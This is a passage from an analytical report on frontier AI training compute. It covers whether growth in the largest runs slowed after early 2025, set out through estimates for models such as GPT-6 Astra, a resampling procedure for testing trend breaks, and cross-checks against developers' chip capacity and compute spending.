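The other public figure for a large 2026 model is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026) repeats a *New York Times* estimate of nearly an octillion calculations, or about 10²⁷. If that is right, GPT-6 used more compute than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI predicted, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP arrived earlier than You expected.

Whether the GPT-6 Astra estimate means that growth resumed depends on which earlier model is the starting point. GPT-6 Astra would have used 15 times as much compute as GPT-5, released little more than a year earlier. Compared with the hardware-based estimate for GPT-4.5, the increase is only about fourfold over more than a year and a half, or roughly 2.4x per year. GPT-5 is a poor starting point for measuring growth in the largest runs because OpenAI had already trained a bigger model.

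A run of 10²⁷ FLOP by October 2026 implies growth of about 2.9x per year since GPT-4. If compute had grown 5x per year, the largest run would have reached 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then, counting from GPT-4, or 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, counting from Grok 4. GPT-6 Astra is well short of both figures.

An error in one estimate probably wouldn't close that gap. Growth to GPT-6 Astra would be 3.8x per year if GPT-4's compute were at the bottom of its 90% interval, or 4.0x if GPT-6 Astra used three times the reported figure. Both errors together would bring it to about 5x. A larger run that nobody has estimated would also restore the trend. The public figures therefore suggest that growth in the largest runs slowed after early 2025, but they are too few and too rough to establish the size or date of the slowdown.

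Pretraining loss may eventually help show whether growth has slowed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes it as a measure of how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Anthropic have now both published how their pretraining loss changed over time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). This suggests that OpenAI has returned to improving pretraining. However, loss falls with better data and algorithms as well as with more compute, and the two companies measure it on different text, so nobody can convert these curves directly into FLOP.

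Future slowdowns may also be deliberate. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to work on security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). If training compute grows 5x per year, six weeks of growth is about 20%, which is far too small to detect in outside estimates. A pause would have to last much longer to show up in the trend.

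### Task horizons and compute

The same gaps affect research on what AI agents can do. METR measures a model's task horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI found that growth in task horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024, six months after the acceleration in its capabilities index.

Neither date depends on training compute, so tripling the compute estimate for GPT-4 would not change either one. For the capabilities index, Epoch AI plotted the scores of 17 record-setting models against their release dates and tested 5,000 possible dates for a change in slope. The line with a change in slope had a better BIC than the straight line in about 80% of resamples, and the 90% interval for the date of the change ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

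Epoch AI says the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. Testing whether more compute was also responsible requires both a horizon and a compute estimate for the same models. Costa found only seven systems with both, and none was open-weight. Epoch AI's table of METR results has both for 15 of 33 entries, but nine of those 15 are open-weight models, including two versions each of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

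The gaps in compute data are worst around the break. Epoch AI's table has no compute value for o1-preview, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, or o1, all of which came out between September and December 2024. Those values would show whether compute changed when progress sped up.

The available pairs don't suggest a simple relationship.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Task horizon (minutes) |
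|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 18 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 56 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 110 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 137 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 54 |

Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about the same horizon as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an eighth of the estimated compute. Grok 4 has more than seven times the estimated compute of GPT-5 without a clear advantage, although their margins of error overlap.

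GPT-5's horizon was 26 times as long as GPT-4's. Using the central compute estimates, a forecaster who attributed the whole increase to compute would conclude that ten times more compute makes the horizon about 680 times longer. If GPT-5's compute were at the top of its estimated range, that factor would be 27. If it were at the bottom, GPT-5 would have used less compute than GPT-4, so compute could not explain any of the increase.

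Whether compute appears to rise or fall between two models can depend on the estimation method. With the table's cost-based estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compute rises by about a quarter from that model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the estimate imputed from benchmarks, 3.6 × 10²⁵, it falls slightly. The horizon tripled between the two models. Radar Digital reports that they had nearly identical pretraining loss, which makes better post-training a more likely explanation for the longer horizon than a larger pretraining run.

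The horizon measurements can also be hard to compare over time, because METR has revised its test. Costa compared seven systems measured with both versions and found that a doubling of the horizon in the old version corresponded to an increase of about 2.3x in the new one. Switching versions partway through a series would therefore make progress seem to speed up by about a fifth on a logarithmic scale, half the acceleration that Epoch AI found. The entries in Epoch AI's table all cite the same METR study, so a switch probably didn't cause that acceleration, but it could affect a trend extended into 2026.

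Newer models are also reaching the limits of the test. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours, near the top of what METR can measure. An analyst plotting horizon against compute would have only a minimum horizon for this model and no official compute figure.

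## How can an analyst check whether a break survives the uncertainty?

An analyst can test a trend break by changing every compute estimate at random, within its likely error, and searching for the break again. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often a break still appears and how far its date moves. Some errors, such as models missing from the database, need separate tests. The analyst can also check the result against data from outside the database on developers' chips and spending.

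### The procedure

The analyst first saves a dated copy of the database, because its values change. Anyone who repeats an old analysis on current data may be testing different numbers, as with the two AlphaGo systems. The analyst then labels each estimate with its method and any other estimates it depends on, preferably before running any search, so that the results can't influence the labels.

Next, the analyst draws a new compute value for every model. On a base-10 logarithmic scale:

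drawn value = recorded value + shared error + individual error

In each repetition, all models estimated from the same source share one error, and each model's individual error is added to it. Suppose the shared error for benchmark-imputed models is −0.20 orders of magnitude in one repetition. If GPT-4o's individual error is +0.10, its total error is −0.10, and its estimate falls from 3.8 × 10²⁵ to 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's individual error is −0.15, its total error is −0.35, and its estimate falls from 3.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

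Sometimes the evidence has two possible readings, and a value between them would fit neither. Epoch AI had this problem when it estimated OpenAI's computing capacity from the company's power figures, which might cover only the computing equipment or the whole data center. It assumed they covered only the equipment in 90% of its draws and the whole data center in the other 10%. The same approach suits GPT-4.5, whose hardware-based estimate is 3.6 times its benchmark-based one.

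The analyst must also choose the frontier models again in each repetition, because the drawn values determine which models rank in the top ten. Ranking by drawn values tends to favor models whose values are too high. If two models used equal compute and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 0.4 orders of magnitude, the higher estimate will be too high by a factor of about 1.7 on average. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the factor is 1.14. If errors are larger for recent models, this selection effect alone can make growth look faster. The analyst can see how much the effect matters by doing a second run with the original list of frontier models.

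The analyst then runs the full break search, fitting a straight line, a kink and a jump, and trying every permitted date. Refitting only the growth rates around the original date would hide the uncertainty in the date.

Finally, the analyst reports how often a break appears and how widely its dates are spread. A chart of the dates is better than an average, which could fall between two clusters, where there are few dates. If many dates fall at the edge of the permitted range, the search limits may be determining the break date.

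A search for breaks can find them in noise, so the share of repetitions with a break is not the probability that the break is real. To see how often the search finds false breaks, the analyst can run the same procedure on artificial data with steady growth. A break that appears about as often in the artificial data as in the real data has little support.

### How this differs from an ordinary bootstrap

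An ordinary bootstrap resamples the models but keeps their compute values fixed, so it misses shared errors. Redrawing the compute values varies the estimates while keeping the same set of models. An analyst can combine the two methods by drawing the errors first and then resampling the models, so that a model that appears twice in a sample has the same compute value both times.

Redrawing partly counts independent errors twice. Adding an independent error of 0.36 orders of magnitude to each frontier model would raise the typical distance from the trend line from 0.7 to about 0.79 orders of magnitude, making a real break slightly harder to find. A break that survives this added noise is more convincing, but one that disappears may still be real. A run with only the shared errors can help show whether the added noise made the break disappear.

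### A specification to reproduce

The table gives the standard deviation of each error, in orders of magnitude, for a simulation of frontier models. Most values come from published ranges, treated as 90% intervals, but some are assumptions that a reader may want to change.

| Basis of the estimate | Individual error | Shared error | Reason for the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own figures | 0.15 | None | Average gap of 1.4x between hardware estimates and operation counts |
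| Hardware details | 0.21 | Utilisation: 0.07 | GPT-4's interval; utilisation of 30% to 50% |
| Training cost | 0.27 | Utilisation: 0.07; chip price: 0.09 | Range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet; $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour |
| Benchmark scores | 0.25 | Reference models: 0.25 | Epoch AI's test on known models, assuming half the variance is shared |
| Multiple of another model's compute | 0.10 | The other model's whole error | Assumption |

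The simulation has seven steps:

1. Save a dated copy of Epoch AI's database. Use every model released since 2010 that has a compute estimate, keeping one release per base model.
2. In each of 10,000 repetitions, draw one value for each shared error and one individual error per model, all from normal distributions centered on zero. Hardware-based and cost-based estimates share the same utilisation error.
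3. For GPT-4.5, use the hardware-based estimate in 80% of repetitions, with a median of 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a standard deviation of 0.25. Otherwise, use the benchmark-based estimate with the errors in the table.
4. Keep the models that ranked in the top ten at release by their drawn values, then drop those released before 2018.
5. Fit a straight line, a kink, and a jump with a change of slope. For BIC, these have three, five and six parameters, including the size of the scatter. Test the first day of each month that leaves at least ten models on each side, then repeat with a minimum of five.
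6. Count a break if the best bent or broken line has a BIC at least two points below the straight line's. Record its type, date and growth rates.
7. Fit a straight line to the recorded frontier values, shuffle the errors around it to make artificial data without a break, and apply the same error draws and break search.

With 10,000 repetitions, a result near 50% has a standard error of half a percentage point. More repetitions would make the result more precise but wouldn't correct badly chosen error sizes.

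All these errors average zero, so the basic simulation includes no steady drift. A second run can add drift by shifting each imputed value by d orders of magnitude for every year between the model's release and Llama 3's in April 2024. The shift is downward for models released after Llama 3 and upward for earlier ones. The analyst draws one d per repetition from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.15, which corresponds to efficiency gains of about 2x to 6x per year. If a break appears in only one of the two runs, the finding depends on how fast training methods improved.

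### Removing or revising one model

The simulation changes every estimate at once, so it doesn't show which model a break depends on. To find out, the analyst can repeat the search three times for each model, first without the model, then with its estimate tripled, and then with its estimate divided by three. For a sample of 60 models, that takes 180 searches.

This test detects a break that depends on one bad estimate, but it can miss errors shared by several models. Removing AlphaGo Zero from the older data, for example, would have left AlphaGo Master's inflated value in place. The analyst should therefore also remove or revise estimates in groups, such as all those for one developer's models or all those based on one leak.

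### Dropping the imputed values

Removing every benchmark-imputed value detects a break caused by errors from the reference models or from drift, even if those errors are larger than the simulation allows. It does not detect errors in leaks or cost figures, and it can miss imputation errors in estimates that combine a benchmark-based figure with other inputs.

The test also changes the sample, because many of the leading closed models from late 2023 to early 2025 drop out and smaller models take their places in the top ten. Growth could then appear to slow in that period even if every imputed value was correct. To check for this, the analyst can repeatedly remove the same number of non-imputed models with similar dates and ranks. If the break moves just as far, the smaller sample is probably the cause. The comparison will be imperfect, because few leading closed models from those years have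 compute estimates made in other ways.

### Filling in missing large runs

Neither of those tests can show the effect of models that have no estimate, including most of the large closed models of 2026. The analyst can add them with low and high values, for example:

| Model | Low (FLOP) | High (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2.9 × 10²⁷ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁷ |

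The low value for Mythos 5 is Vladimir Nesov's revised guess for the related Fable 5.0. The low value for GPT-6 Astra is based on the assumption that OpenAI used at least as much compute for it as the hardware-based estimate gives for GPT-4.5.

The high values come from the size of data centers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, had computing power equivalent to 470,000 H100s in December 2025. With three months of 8-bit training at 40% utilisation, the hardware formula gives:

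470,000 × (90 × 86,400) × 1,979 × 10¹² × 0.4 = 2.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The same calculation for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at its estimated May 2026 size of 510,000 H100-equivalents, gives 3.1 × 10²⁷. These values are generous because the calculation treats a whole site as available to one run, but they aren't strict limits, since a developer could train for longer or use several sites.

The analyst needs to test combinations in which some missing runs are set low and others high, as well as setting them all low and then all high, because those two cases alone don't cover the full range of growth rates. Suppose one missing model came out in January 2026 and another in December, and each could have used anywhere from 3 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Compute doesn't grow between them if both are set low or both high, but it grows tenfold if the first is set low and the second high.

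This test shows whether missing models could create or hide a break. It doesn't detect errors in the recorded estimates, and it can't include large models that outsiders don't know exist.

### Checks from developers' total compute

Other data can show whether developers had the resources for continued growth. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates the total computing capacity that five developers use. OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, or roughly 4x per year. The next table gives the estimates for all five developers in thousands of H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets.

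| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384 (276 to 485) | 1,740 (1,250 to 2,190) | 4.5x |
| Google DeepMind | 420 (214 to 775) | 1,580 (1,010 to 2,550) | 3.8x |
| Anthropic | 209 (145 to 298) | 1,190 (842 to 1,720) | 5.7x |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248 (124 to 480) | 996 (606 to 1,640) | 4.0x |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203 (171 to 237) | 635 (587 to 787) | 3.1x |

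OpenAI's figures are among the better ones because the company disclosed its power capacity. If the errors in the estimates for the two dates were independent, the 90% interval for OpenAI's growth in 2025 would be about 3.0x to 6.7x. The real interval should be narrower, because misreading the power figures would affect both estimates. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI had to guess how much of Google's compute the lab received in 2024, and calls the result "a fairly unprincipled guess".

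Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's capacity from its cloud spending. This gave 506,000 H100-equivalents for the end of 2024, about a third higher than the power-based estimate, and 1.64 million for the end of 2025, very close to the power-based estimate. Estimated growth in 2025 was therefore 3.2x based on spending and 4.5x based on power. Both methods cover too few dates to locate a break.

### Checks from spending and chip sales

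Spending data are more recent. In November 2026, Epoch AI's Josh You put the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at 3x per year in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Growth over shorter periods is less certain. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, an increase of 2.7x. Epoch AI allows an error of about 20% either way in each figure and assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, which gives a range of about 2.3x to 3.3x. If the errors were independent, the range would be 2.1x to 3.5x.

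Spending can also grow faster than compute if prices rise. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that about half of Anthropic's $9.9 billion third-quarter bill came from short-term commitments. Anthropic said these cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. But newer chips usually provide more computing power per dollar, so compute can grow faster than spending.

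Growth in chip sales did slow. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x per year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Epoch AI found some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but this further slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

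The unit affects these growth rates too. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, capacity grew 2.6x in a year when measured in 8-bit operations, but 4.6x when measured by how much work it could do running AI agents. The 8-bit measure is closer to training compute.

A slowdown in chip sales takes time to affect released models. Epoch AI assumes that chips go into use six weeks to six months after they are sold, and GPT-4.5's training probably began in May 2024, nine months before its release. With those delays, a sales slowdown at the start of 2024 would affect new models between about November 2024 and April 2025, close to the apparent slowdown in the largest training runs after early 2025.

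The timing is only weak evidence of a connection, because developers can get a larger share of the chips. The five developers' combined capacity grew about 4.2x in 2025, based on central estimates, while chip sales grew 2.5x. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x per year. A general shortage of compute is therefore unlikely to explain a slowdown in training runs in 2025.

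### Why total compute only limits the largest run

Developers use most of their compute for things other than the final training runs of released models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference (running models for users). Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of the research and development total, or about $480 million, which is 7% of OpenAI's combined compute spending of $6.8 billion.

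These figures are approximate. They come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI had spread its research costs over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the research figure to $2 billion. If OpenAI had spread the costs over three years, research and development would total $6 billion, and final runs would be 8% of that.

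The share also varies between companies and over time. Denain and Wu found that final runs took 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. At OpenAI, inference rose from about a quarter of compute spending in 2024 to roughly half of compute in 2025.

Such changes make it hard to infer the growth of training runs from total compute. Suppose a developer's total compute grows 4x per year for two years. If the largest run's share of it falls from 10% to 5%, the largest run grows only 2.8x per year. If the share rises instead to 20%, the largest run grows 5.7x per year.

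A company's total compute sets an upper limit on the size of its training runs. At 40% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025 could perform about 1.1 × 10²⸠operations in three months. GPT-6 Astra's reported training compute, about 10²⁷ FLOP, is less than a tenth of that. A run of 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough to keep growth since GPT-4 at 5x per year, would have used about two-thirds of the end-2025 capacity for three months. OpenAI added more capacity during 2026, so such a run was physically possible, but it would have left much less compute for customers and experiments.
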